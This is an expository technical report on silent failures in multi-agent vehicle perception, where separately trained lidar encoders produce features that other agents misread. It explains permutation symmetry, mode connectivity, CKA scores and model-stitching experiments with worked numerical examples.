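# Silent failures in multi-agent perception: feature mismatch between separately trained models

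## How machines share what they perceive, and what makes a failure silent

In cooperative perception, also called collaborative or multi-agent perception, several machines share what their sensors pick up so that each can detect objects outside its own view. The machines, or agents, are mostly cars and roadside units (sensors and a computer mounted on a pole, usually at a junction), though the same methods suit robots. Better software cannot stop other objects from blocking a single vehicle's line of sight or laser returns from thinning out with distance. The ego agent receives information from the other agents, called its collaborators, and makes the final detections.

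Many of the most accurate systems exchange features rather than sensor recordings or finished detections. Features are the internal numbers that a neural network computes as it turns recordings into detections, and they have no agreed meaning outside the network that produced them. If two agents' networks were trained separately, the ego agent can misread the features it receives and detect fewer objects than it would alone, while nothing in the system reports a fault.

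### One scene, from laser scan to detection

A pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van parked at the kerb. The ego vehicle carries a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points, but the van blocks its beams from reaching the pedestrian. A second car, coming the other way, has a clear line of sight to the pedestrian. Situations like this are easy to stage in a simulator. *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) shows a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while vehicles at the roadside block its view of the oncoming traffic.

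The two cars first exchange their poses (position and heading). The second car's encoder, the part of its network that turns raw sensor data into features, converts the scan into a feature map, which is a grid of cells seen from above with a list of numbers in each cell. The car compresses the map and sends it to the ego vehicle, which shifts and rotates the grid to line up with its own map. The cell where the second car's lidar hit the pedestrian now lies over a cell that the van hides from the ego vehicle. A fusion module combines the two lists of numbers, cell by cell. The detection head, the last few layers of the network, turns the result into boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. If all goes well, one box surrounds the pedestrian.

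Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoDS*, write these steps as a chain of functions. In slightly simplified notation, with x₁ for the ego's scan and x₂ for the collaborator's:

y = D( F( E₁(x₁), P(E₂(x₂)) ) )

E₁ and E₂ are the two encoders, P moves the collaborator's features into the ego's coordinates, F fuses the features, D detects objects, and y is the resulting list of boxes. The rest of this report covers what happens when E₁ and E₂ differ.

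In some systems, such as *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), collaborators move their laser points into the ego's coordinates before encoding them. Encoders discard points beyond a set range, and it is better to lose points far from the ego than points far from the collaborator. On one of the detection scores explained below, this order reached 71.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 when the ego moved the encoded features instead. However, a collaborator then has to encode its scan separately for every vehicle it serves.

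### What a feature map holds

In V2X-ViT, the map that enters the fusion module has 176 by 48 cells, each covering about 1.6 by 1.6 metres of road. Each cell holds 256 numbers, one per channel, for a total of just over two million numbers per agent. The layers after the encoder learn how to use the channels during training, without engineers assigning a role to each one. For example, the layers may learn to treat a high value in one channel together with a low value in another as evidence for the side of a car.

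Most experiments on feature mismatch use an encoder called PointPillars, which Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) designed for single cars. It divides the ground into small squares and treats the column of air above each square as a pillar. It describes each laser point in a pillar with nine numbers: three coordinates, the strength of the reflection, the point's distance from the average of the pillar's points along each of three axes, and its offset from the pillar's centre along two. A learned layer turns these nine numbers into 64, and for each of the 64 channels the encoder keeps only the largest value from any point in the pillar. It then puts the results back on the grid to form something like an image with 64 colours, which ordinary image-processing layers refine at three scales. Work on shared perception usually counts these layers as part of the encoder too. Earlier detectors often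 began with hand-written rules for describing each column, so an engineer could say what every number in that first description stood for. PointPillars learns these features instead, and all its weights, the numbers that a network adjusts in training, start from random values. It processed 62 scans per second and beat the other lidar-only detectors in the paper's comparison, which helps explain why so much later work builds on it.

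### How the experiments keep score

A detector's box rarely fits its object exactly, so a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as a hit. The rule is the overlap between predicted and true box, known as intersection over union: the region both boxes cover, divided by the region that at least one of them covers. Take a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and a predicted box of the same size that sits 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the overlap is 0.6. That is a hit if the threshold is 0.5 and a miss if it is 0.7. (With three-dimensional boxes the calculation uses volumes. If the heights agree, the ratio stays the same.)

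Average precision, or AP, extends this to a whole set of predictions. Suppose there are four cars and the detector outputs four boxes, which the scorer ranks by confidence. The boxes ranked first, second and fourth fit cars, the third fits nothing, and one car goes undetected. For each box that fits a car, precision is the share of boxes up to that rank that are right, which gives 1, 1 and 0.75. The undetected car counts as zero, so the AP@0.5 is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 on a scale from 0 to 100. Now suppose the second box is the one that sits a metre too far forward. At the stricter threshold only the first and fourth boxes count, so the same output has an AP@0.7 of (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 38. Benchmarks differ a little in how they average, but all of them need the true boxes, which come from human labellers or a simulator and are not available to a car on the road.

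Nearly all the results come from four datasets. OPV2V contains 11,464 simulated moments of traffic in which two to seven connected cars share data. V2XSet, which was introduced with V2X-ViT, is also simulated and includes roadside units as well as cars. For DAIR-V2X, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022) drove a sensor-equipped car through 28 Beijing junctions that also had roadside sensors. V2V4Real, from Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023), contains 20,000 lidar frames that a Tesla and a Ford Fusion recorded while driving together in and around Columbus, Ohio. The older datasets are still used; *ViCo3D* (2026), for example, reports results on both DAIR-V2X and V2XSet.

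The evaluations on OPV2V, V2XSet and V2V4Real count only vehicles, so most of the scores don't measure whether a system detects the pedestrian behind the van. DAIR-V2X does label pedestrians. Results from simulation also transfer poorly to the road. When Xu and colleagues trained five fusion systems on the simulated OPV2V data and tested them on V2V4Real, AP@0.5 was 34 to 42 points lower than after training on the real recordings. Every agent in that test ran the same weights, so the drop came from the choice of training data rather than from agents misreading one another.

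### Three things to send, and what each costs

The second car could have sent its raw laser points, its features, or just a box marked "pedestrian". The literature names these options after the stage at which the agents combine their information: early fusion for raw data, intermediate fusion for features, and late fusion for detections. "Feature fusion" and "detection fusion" are plainer names for the last two. The message sizes in the table come from V2V4Real, and Xu and colleagues obtained the OPV2V scores with PointPillars in the simulator's standard towns.

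| What collaborators send | Message size | V2V4Real, AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 | OPV2V, AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.8 / 22.0 | 67.9 / 60.2 |
| Detections | 0.003 MB | 55.0 / 26.7 | 85.8 / 78.1 |
| Raw laser points | 0.96 MB | 59.7 / 32.1 | 89.1 / 80.0 |
| Features, compressed 32-fold | 0.20 MB (V2V4Real) | 60.7–66.5 / 31.8–36.9 | 90.8 / 81.5 |

Detection boxes take little bandwidth but omit any evidence the sender judged too weak to report. Raw points keep everything but fill the radio channel. Features score best on both datasets, except that the weakest of the five feature-fusion methods on V2V4Real falls just short of raw points at the stricter threshold. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of features over raw data to the learned fusion module in OPV2V, which weighs the agents' contributions at each location, whereas the raw-data system simply merges the point clouds.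 *V2VNet* (2020) had already called compressed features the best compromise between accuracy and bandwidth, and most research since has taken the same approach.

Without the 32-fold compression, the feature map would be about 6.4 MB, nearly seven times the size of the raw scan. Sending it at 27 megabits per second, the radio speed that both OPV2V and V2X-ViT assume, would take almost two seconds, while a new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds. The compressed map would take about 60 milliseconds to send, and a list of boxes would take 1 millisecond. The compressor is also learned, with layers on the sender's side and matching layers on the receiver's side, so it adds one more place where separately trained systems would have to be compatible.

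### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is a loss of accuracy in which every output is well formed and no check reports a fault. In the scene with the van, the collaborator's feature map arrives complete, with the right number of cells and channels. The fusion module runs without error, and the detection head returns a well-formed list of boxes that omits the pedestrian. The output has the same form it would have if the road were empty.

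A feature mismatch is silent, unlike a crash, which stops the program, or a lost message, where the ego agent can notice the gap and fall back on its own sensors. It also differs from an attack, in which someone crafts a message to deceive, because every party is honest and every component works as its maker built it. *Breaking Data Silos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists delay, lossy links, position errors and attacks as known problems with their own repairs, separate from the problem it studies.

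Position error is the hardest of these to tell apart from feature mismatch, because it can also be silent. Both show up as missed objects, but position error puts readable features in the wrong cells, while mismatch makes features unreadable even when they are in the right cells. Xu and colleagues tested V2XSet with position errors of typically 0.2 metres, heading errors of 0.2 degrees and a delay of 100 milliseconds. AP@0.7 fell from 71.0 to 38.4 for sharing raw points and from 62.0 to 30.7 for sharing detections, both below the 40.2 that the ego vehicle scored alone. A low score can therefore be attributed to mismatch only if the experimenter has kept position and timing exact. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes accurate poses and no delay for this reason.

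The same paper sorts the differences between two encoders' features into spatial resolution, number of channels, and patterns. Differences in resolution or channel count change the shape of the data, so a program can detect them before it fuses anything. The patterns differed when Xu and colleagues fed one scene to PointPillars and to another encoder, VoxelNet, with objects showing up as low values in the first map and high values in the second. Two encoders with the same architecture and settings produce maps of the same shape, so only their patterns can differ, and a shape check can't detect that difference.

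### Two reference points and the assumption under test

A mismatched system's score means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy when all agents share one set of weights. The other is the no-fusion baseline, the ego agent's accuracy with only its own sensors. Li and colleagues report both for four feature-fusion methods, all using PointPillars. AttFuse, from the OPV2V paper, and V2VAM rely on attention, a learned weighting of inputs. V2X-ViT and CoBEVT build on transformers, networks made up largely of attention layers.

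| System | OPV2V, AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 | V2XSet, AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No-fusion baseline | 67.9 / 60.2 | 60.6 / 40.2 |
| AttFuse, shared weights | 90.7 / 81.0 | 79.2 / 64.1 |
| V2VAM, shared weights | 91.6 / 84.9 | 90.2 / 81.6 |
| V2X-ViT, shared weights | 90.2 / 79.2 | 88.2 / 71.2 |
| CoBEVT, shared weights | 92.5 / 85.2 | 84.4 / 66.0 |

A mismatched system that scores between the two reference points has lost part of the benefit of cooperation, but the ego vehicle still does better with its collaborators' data than without it. If the system scores below the baseline, the ego vehicle would do better to ignore its collaborators. The baseline is easier to beat than it looks, because on OPV2V and V2XSet the list of objects to find includes every vehicle that at least one agent's laser hit, so the ego agent working alone loses points for cars it could not have detected. A fused system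 that scores even lower must have spoiled detections that the ego agent would have got right alone, or added false ones. Li and colleagues measured scores below the baseline.

The high figures in the table depend on the assumption that agents with the same architecture can use one another's features, meaning that a detection head trained on one encoder's output also works on the other's. Most of the field makes this assumption without comment, and researchers satisfy it by giving every agent an identical copy of one trained network. Li and colleagues express the condition as equal encoder weights and expect it to fail in practice. Companies that build on the same open platform may well end up with the same architecture. But recordings and labels are expensive and commercially sensitive, so each company trains on its own data and ends up with different weights. The two encoders then produce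 different feature maps from the same point cloud. The companies could in principle train a single model together by exchanging parameters instead of recordings, which is called federated learning, but Li and colleagues doubt that competitors would cooperate. Xu and colleagues point out that the assumption can also fail within a single company if some of its cars run an older software version.

Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch to private data, but separate training may also contribute. PointPillars starts from random weights, so two companies that train it separately will usually start from different ones, even if their recordings are identical. In the field, different data and separate training nearly always occur together, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

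## Theory: why two copies of one network learn different features

Two companies could train PointPillars on the same recordings and still end up with incompatible features. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, but they differ in which channel carries which feature. Random choices during training determine which setting a run reaches. Different training data is a separate cause of further mismatch, which may be harder to correct.

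### Reordering a layer

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Its output is one number, and in an encoder's last layer each unit fills one channel. A network with a single hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

W₁ has one row of weights per hidden unit, and W₂ has one column per hidden unit. The nonlinear function η acts on each unit's value separately.

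A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying W₁ by P shuffles the hidden units, and multiplying W₂ by the transpose Pᵀ shuffles the next layer's weights to match. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, show in one line that the network's output stays the same:

W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The first step works because η applies the same function to every unit, so shuffling the units before or after η gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P. This property is called permutation symmetry. In the image-style layers of an encoder, the same shuffle applies to the channels of every cell, so a car stays in its place on the grid and only the order of the numbers describing it changes.

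A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so two units have 2 orderings and four have 24. For the 256 channels of the map that enters V2X-ViT's fusion module, the number of orderings has 507 digits. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the total by its own number of orderings.

Nothing in ordinary training favours one of these orderings. The usual methods draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, so all orders of a given set of starting weights are equally likely. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step during training, also applies the same rule to every unit. If two runs start from the same weights in a different order and use the same data, their networks differ only in the order of their units throughout training. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that the starting weights determine which unit ends up with which feature.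 Even if two companies' encoders learned exactly the same 256 features, the chance of finding them in the same order would be one in 256! (256 factorial).

Any ordering works as long as every agent uses the same one, which is why identical copies of one network cooperate without trouble.

### Two correct networks that fail together

Suppose network A represents an object by two features, (3, 1), and its detection head gives them the weights (2, −1). The output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Network B is A with its two units swapped. Its features are (1, 3), its weights are (−1, 2), and its output is also 5. If an output of at least 4 counts as a detection, both networks detect the object.

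Suppose A is the ego agent and B sends it features. A fusion module that averages the two lists gets (2, 2), which A's weights turn into 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. A module that takes the larger number in each position gets (3, 3), which gives an output of 3. Both outputs are below 4, so the fused system misses an object that each network would have found alone. With two identical copies of A, either rule would have fused (3, 1) with (3, 1) and given an output of 5. The failure is silent because neither (2, 2) nor (3, 3) looks wrong.

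For the pedestrian behind the van, the ego agent's own features in that cell might be (0, 0). With the larger-number rule, combining these with an identical copy's (3, 1) gives an output of 5, and A detects the pedestrian. Combining them with B's (1, 3) gives −1, and A misses the pedestrian. A loses only what cooperation would have added, whereas in the earlier case, where A could see the object itself, fusion spoiled a detection it had already made.

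### Rescaling and mixing

Most encoders, PointPillars included, use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It is therefore possible to make a unit's incoming weights ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller without changing the network's output. If D is a diagonal matrix of positive factors, one per unit, then

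W₂D⁻¹ η(DW₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The orderings of a layer are at least finite in number, whereas these factors can take any positive value.

Differences in scale can also make the system report objects that aren't there. Suppose that for an empty patch of road A's features are (0.5, 0.2), which its weights (2, −1) turn into an output of 0.8. A twin whose first unit is ten times larger has features (5, 0.2) and weights (0.2, −1), which also give 0.8. The average of the two feature lists is (2.75, 0.2). A's weights turn this into 5.3, so the system reports an object.

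Layers with no nonlinear function between them allow still more changes. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) study linear networks, where any invertible matrix M and its inverse can be inserted between two layers without changing the output, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁. Each new feature can then be a mix of all the old ones. For example, a twin of A could hold the sum and the difference of A's two features. ReLU prevents this mixing, because mixing numbers and then setting the negative ones to zero generally gives a different result from setting them to zero first.

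The table applies each change to the object from the example. Every twin outputs 5 when it works alone.

| Change | Where it leaves the output the same | Twin's features | Twin's weights | Average of both feature lists, with A's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Any layer whose units the nonlinear function treats alike | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | 2 |
| Rescaling | ReLU layers | (30, 1) | (0.2, −1) | 32 |
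| Mixing | Linear layers | (4, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 5.5 |

The mixed twin happens to pass the threshold, so a detection can still succeed when the basis (the choice of what each channel stands for) is incompatible.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) places such changes in a hierarchy. Rotations fall between reordering and free mixing. They do not change what some transformer layers compute, because the normalisation in those layers depends only on the length of a feature list, not its direction. The type of change determines how much information a converter between two encoders would need. For 256 channels, a reordering takes 256 positions, a rescaling takes 256 factors, and a general mix takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers.

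### What different training data adds

All of these changes can arise even when both encoders are trained on identical data, and the right conversion reverses them without loss. Different training data can cause further mismatches. If a company's recordings contain no electric scooters, its encoder may have no feature that responds to them, and no conversion of its channels will produce one. A feature that both encoders have learned may also respond more strongly in one than in the other, for example because one company's lidar returns denser points.

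Training data also affects the features through normalisation. Many networks, including PointPillars, subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation, using values stored during training. Suppose a channel's raw value is 12. If the training recordings had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the normalised value is 1. If they had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, it is 2. Two encoders with otherwise equal weights could therefore produce different features. This follows from how the operation works, not from a measurement on vehicles. The difference is a shift and a rescaling, so it is easy to reverse unless a ReLU has already removed the negative values.

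Networks can also agree on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones. Bürgin and colleagues point out that real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If two pixels nearly always have the same brightness, a unit that uses one behaves like a unit that uses the other, except in scenes where the pixels differ. By the same reasoning, two encoders could produce matching features in the two cities where their makers recorded training data and different features in a third.

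The two causes are distinct in principle, but the distinction is useful only if runs on identical data learn the same features in a different basis. Such runs might also learn partly different features.

### Do separately trained networks match after reordering?

Most research on this question averages the weights of two networks and tests the result. The loss is the error measure that training reduces, written L here. For networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between them:

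barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Two separately trained networks usually don't, because averaging them combines units that do different jobs, much as fusion did with (3, 1) and (1, 3). Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barrier disappears for sufficiently wide networks once the units of one are reordered to match those of the other.

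*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes a property that provides the link to features. When a reordering has connected two networks, each layer of the averaged network outputs roughly the average of the two originals' outputs at that layer. This is indirect evidence about whether one network can use another's features, while similarity measures and stitching examine the features themselves.

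Reordering can remove most of the barrier. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on the same small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with different starting weights and data order. Reordering reduced the barrier, measured in classification error, from around 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8.

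The conditions for this are demanding, though. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that *Git Re-Basin*, the paper that first demonstrated the effect, needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation, but width still matters. When Kiss and colleagues tested ResNet-20, another image classifier, barriers stayed large after reordering at both the standard width and twice that width. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks mathematically. They found that in sufficiently wide networks the barrier after reordering shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so halving it takes four times as many units. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*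 (2025) reports that greater depth raises the barrier. An encoder that must process lidar data in real time has little room to be made 32 times wider.

A barrier that remains after reordering does not prove that the features differ. As Sharma and colleagues stress, the best reordering is too hard to find exactly, so a better one may exist. The networks may also need more than a reordering to align. In small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Theus and colleagues measured a barrier of 1.69 for plain averaging. It fell to 0.45 when they allowed only reordering in the main path through the network, and to zero when they also allowed rotations there. For small GPT-2 language models, the figures were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

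The conjecture also has a weak and a strong version, which Sharma and colleagues were the first to separate. In the weak version, any two networks have a reordering that suits that pair, while in the strong version, each network has a single reordering that suits all the others. For ten companies, the weak version would mean 45 conversions, one for every pair, while the strong version would let each company convert once to a common order. Up to 2024, experiments supported only the weak version, and mainly for wide networks. Sharma and colleagues tested the strong version by aligning networks A and B to a third network, C, and measuring the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks grew wider but stayed much higher than after aligning A and B directly. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai reported better evidence for the strong version in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models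 modulo Permutation Symmetries* (2025). They showed that methods designed for two networks can fail with more, and they developed one that left only small barriers between all pairs.

### When averaging works for the wrong reason

It would be natural to conclude that networks with a low barrier can use each other's features. Results from 2025 and 2026 undermine that conclusion. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks without reordering them at all. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points for VGG-11 at 16 times the usual width and by 2.7 points for ResNet-20 at 32 times. They trace this mainly to a condition called reciprocal orthogonality. If a and b are the two networks' features at one layer, and W_A and W_B are the weights of the next layer, the condition is

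W_A b = 0 and W_B a = 0

A's weights map B's features to zero, and B's weights do the same to A's. The averaged network therefore runs both computations without interference. This helps when merging two models, but in cooperative perception it would make the collaborator useless. If a fusion module adds the two feature maps, W_A(a + b) = W_A a, so the ego agent computes what it would have computed alone. If the module averages them, it also halves the ego agent's own signal.

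The condition holds only approximately, and mostly in very wide networks. At ordinary widths, W_A b is usually an unwanted non-zero signal that adds to or subtracts from the ego agent's own. In theory, then, a mismatched collaborator can either have no effect or do harm, and harm is more likely with encoders of normal size.

Different training data makes alignment by similarity much harder. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and also merged networks trained on two halves of CIFAR-10 with no classes in common. In every case, weight matching, the standard way to find the reordering that makes two networks' weights most alike, gave lower accuracy than no reordering. When they searched instead for the reordering with the least interference,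 accuracy came close to that of averaging the two networks' outputs, and for ResNet-20 it was higher (83.3% compared with 79.5%).

Two carmakers' recordings overlap far more than digits and clothing do, so weight matching may not fail as badly for them. Still, the method that worked kept the two networks' features apart instead of trying to match them. The same paper found that weight matching also fell short, though by less, when both networks trained on the same data. Two VGG-11 networks of standard width, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, averaged 86.7% accuracy. Merging them gave 60.9% without reordering, 80.4% with weight matching and 87.0% with the least-interference search.

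### Starting from a shared checkpoint

Two networks that share enough of their early training end up with almost no barrier between them, even without reordering. In the usual experiment, researchers train one parent network for a while, copy it at a checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and finish training each copy separately with the data in a different random order. Sharma and colleagues report from earlier work that the copies must split no earlier than about 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection. In their own VGG-16 experiments, the threshold was about five passes through the data.

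Copies that split before that point end up with large barriers between them in all but the smallest networks, even though they started with identical weights. So two companies can't make their encoders compatible just by agreeing on a random seed.

A plausible explanation is that units have no settled roles at first, so small differences in the data can tip a feature towards one unit or another. Once the roles are settled, two units could swap them only by passing through a stage in which neither performs either role. That would raise the loss, and training moves towards lower loss. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reordering computed from two finished networks lined up their versions from every earlier stage of training, which suggests that units keep their roles for most of training. The layers nearest the input, which belong to the encoder, settled first.

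If several companies download the same public perception model and fine-tune it (continue its training) on their private recordings, their encoders should keep nearly the same order and scale of channels, and most of the arbitrary mismatch should never arise. Evidence from other fields supports this. Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that networks trained from the same pre-trained weights remain linearly connected, and Ito and colleagues note that weight averaging works well for models fine-tuned from one foundation model but remains difficult for independently trained ones. Similarly, when a single company has several software versions on the road, a release fine-tuned from the previous one should stay closer to it than a release trained from scratch.

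Differences caused by the data would remain, including new features, changed sensitivities and updated normalisation values. They should grow with the length of fine-tuning and with how much the companies' recordings differ. The checkpoint experiments do not show how fast, because they changed only the order of the data. A direct test would compare two encoders fine-tuned from a public model with two trained from scratch on the same private recordings. If the prediction is right, the first pair should lose much less accuracy when one encoder's features are fed to the other's detection head.

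Companies that fine-tune their encoders would have a further advantage. Sharma and colleagues found that a reordering computed for one pair of parent networks also aligned copies branched from those parents. If this carries over to vehicles, two companies could compute a conversion between their encoders once and keep using it after each had fine-tuned its own.

Companies could also share just a few weights instead of a whole checkpoint. Bürgin and colleagues study networks in which some weights are fixed at the same random values in every training run. A given feature then needs smaller weights in some units than in others, which steers training towards the same assignment of features to units each time. This can fail when inputs are strongly correlated, because a unit can then often reconstruct the information that its fixed weights block, and units can swap roles again.

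### How much mismatch a fusion module tolerates

None of these results predicts how many objects a mismatched system will miss. Most of the experiments are on image classification, and a loss barrier describes a network built from averaged weights. Cooperative perception leaves both networks' weights intact and combines only their features.

The two-feature example shows why the answer depends on the receiver. Let B's features drift from A's order to the swapped order, (3 − t, 1 + t), as t goes from 0 to 2. If the fusion module averages the features, A's output is 5 − 1.5t, which drops below the threshold of 4 once t passes 2/3. If the module takes the larger value of each feature, the output is 5 − t, and A detects the object until t passes 1. If the threshold were 3, A would detect the object with averaging until t passed 4/3, which is twice as much drift as before. With the larger values,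 A would detect it over the whole range.

Attention-based fusion is even harder to analyse, because it computes each collaborator's weight from the features. It might give unfamiliar features little weight, which would limit the damage, or it might give them a lot because a swapped channel happens to hold a large number. The outcome depends on how the module was trained. If every collaborator in training used a copy of the same encoder, the module was never trained on mismatched features.

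## Laboratory comparisons of separately trained networks

For about a decade, laboratory studies have reported that separately trained networks learn similar features. These studies remove differences in channel order, either by using a similarity score that doesn't depend on the order or by training a small layer to convert one network's features into the other's. Two vehicles that exchange features directly don't correct for these differences, so a network can still fail as soon as it receives the other's features.

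### Similarity scores and what they leave out

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, has been a standard score since Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to the field in 2019. To compare encoders A and B, a researcher feeds both the same inputs and writes A's features as a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per channel. B's features form a second matrix, Y. After subtracting each column's mean,

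CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Take network A from the earlier examples, whose detection head has the weights (2, −1) and reports an object if the output is at least 4. Suppose its features are (3, 1) for a car, (0, 2) for a bush and (0, 0) for empty road. B is the same network with its two channels swapped, so its features are (1, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Every channel has a mean of 1. With the means subtracted and semicolons separating the rows, the matrices are

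X = [2 0; −1 1; −1 −1] and Y = [0 2; 1 −1; −1 −1]

XᵀX = [6 0; 0 2], YᵀY = [2 0; 0 6], XᵀY = [0 6; 2 0]

The squared entries of each product add up to 40, so CKA = 40 / (√40 × √40) = 1, a perfect score. But given B's features, A's head computes 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 for the car and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for the bush, so it misses the car and reports the bush.

CKA depends only on how the inputs relate to one another within each network. The formula amounts to multiplying together the feature lists of every pair of inputs in A, doing the same in B, and comparing the two sets of products. Applying the same channel swap or rotation to every list leaves the products unchanged. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) point out in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that CKA therefore can't be used to find a conversion between two networks, since most of the rotations it rates as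 equally good would be useless to the receiver. Making one channel ten times larger lowers the score, but only to 0.95 in this example.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a score for local structure. For each input, the researcher finds the k other inputs with the closest features in A, does the same in B, and counts how many appear in both sets:

score = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

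N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in A, and N_B(i) is the set in B. Swapping channels changes no distances, so the swapped network gets a perfect score here too. The score also does not measure how far apart the groups of neighbours are or how they are arranged. Suppose each network has a single channel. A gives two cars the values 0 and 1, two vans 10 and 11, and two cyclists 100 and 101, while B swaps the values of the vans and the cyclists. With k = 1, every object's nearest neighbour is the other object of its kind in both networks, so the score is 1. CKA is only 0.11, because the vans are close to the cars in A and the cyclists are close to the cars in B. If A's head reported a motor vehicle for any value below 50, it would report B's cyclists as motor vehicles and miss B's vans.

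Feature exchange can also work when CKA is low. Csiszárik and colleagues joined a trained network to itself through an extra layer, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note that adding a thousand channels of random noise to a network's features would reduce CKA, although the next layer could ignore them. Since exchange can also fail at a score of 1, there is no safe CKA threshold for predicting whether it will work.

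### The stitching experiments of 2021

Stitching comes closer to the practical question, because it tests whether one network can do its job with another's features. The researcher cuts two trained networks at the same depth and joins the early layers of B to the late layers of A through a new layer, s. Only s is trained, and everything else stays frozen. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the extra loss that remains with the best joining layer:

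penalty = min over s of L(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A)

L is the loss, usually the error rate on test images, and ∘ means that the output of the part on the right becomes the input of the part on the left.

In image networks, the joining layer multiplies the channel values in every cell by the same learned matrix. It can reorder, rescale or mix channels, but it can't move values to another place on the grid. In the example, the matrix [0 1; 1 0] turns the swapped network's (1, 3) back into (3, 1), so the penalty is zero. Stitching therefore measures the mismatch that remains after the best conversion of this kind.

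Between them, the two groups tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears glasses. Bansal and colleagues report the increase in error, while Csiszárik and colleagues report accuracy as a share of the receiving network's own accuracy.

| Networks | Difference between the two | Result with a trained joining layer |
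|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and five other designs, CIFAR-10 (Bansal and colleagues) | Starting weights | Error up to 3 points higher |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Bansal and colleagues) | Training with labels or mostly without | Error up to 5 points higher |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (Csiszárik and colleagues) | Starting weights and data order | Close to 100% of the receiver's accuracy at most depths, 80% at the worst |
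| Inception V1, CelebA (Csiszárik and colleagues) | Starting weights | 99.8–100.1% of the receiver's accuracy |
| Inception V1, ImageNet to CelebA (Csiszárik and colleagues) | Training data and task | 97.0–99.8% of the receiver's accuracy |

The last two rows help show how much of the mismatch comes from different training data. When both Inception networks were trained on CelebA, the joining layer removed practically all of the mismatch. When the sender was trained on ImageNet, up to 3% of the accuracy was still lost, mostly at the deepest cuts. A network that always gave the most common answer to each of the 40 questions would reach 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, so a 3% loss is about a quarter of the receiver's advantage over that baseline. The comparison supports the theoretical expectation that a simple conversion can undo the effects of separate training but not all the effects of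 different data. However, it covers only one pair of datasets, and ImageNet and CelebA differ in task as well as content.

Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of images from the same collection, and these stitched about as well as networks trained on the same images. Training models on different recordings may therefore cause little mismatch if the recordings show the same kinds of scene. In another test, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, whereas early layers trained on 5,000 made it worse, especially when the networks were joined in the middle. CKA between the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks fell as low as 0 at some depths, so it did not indicate that the better features were usable.

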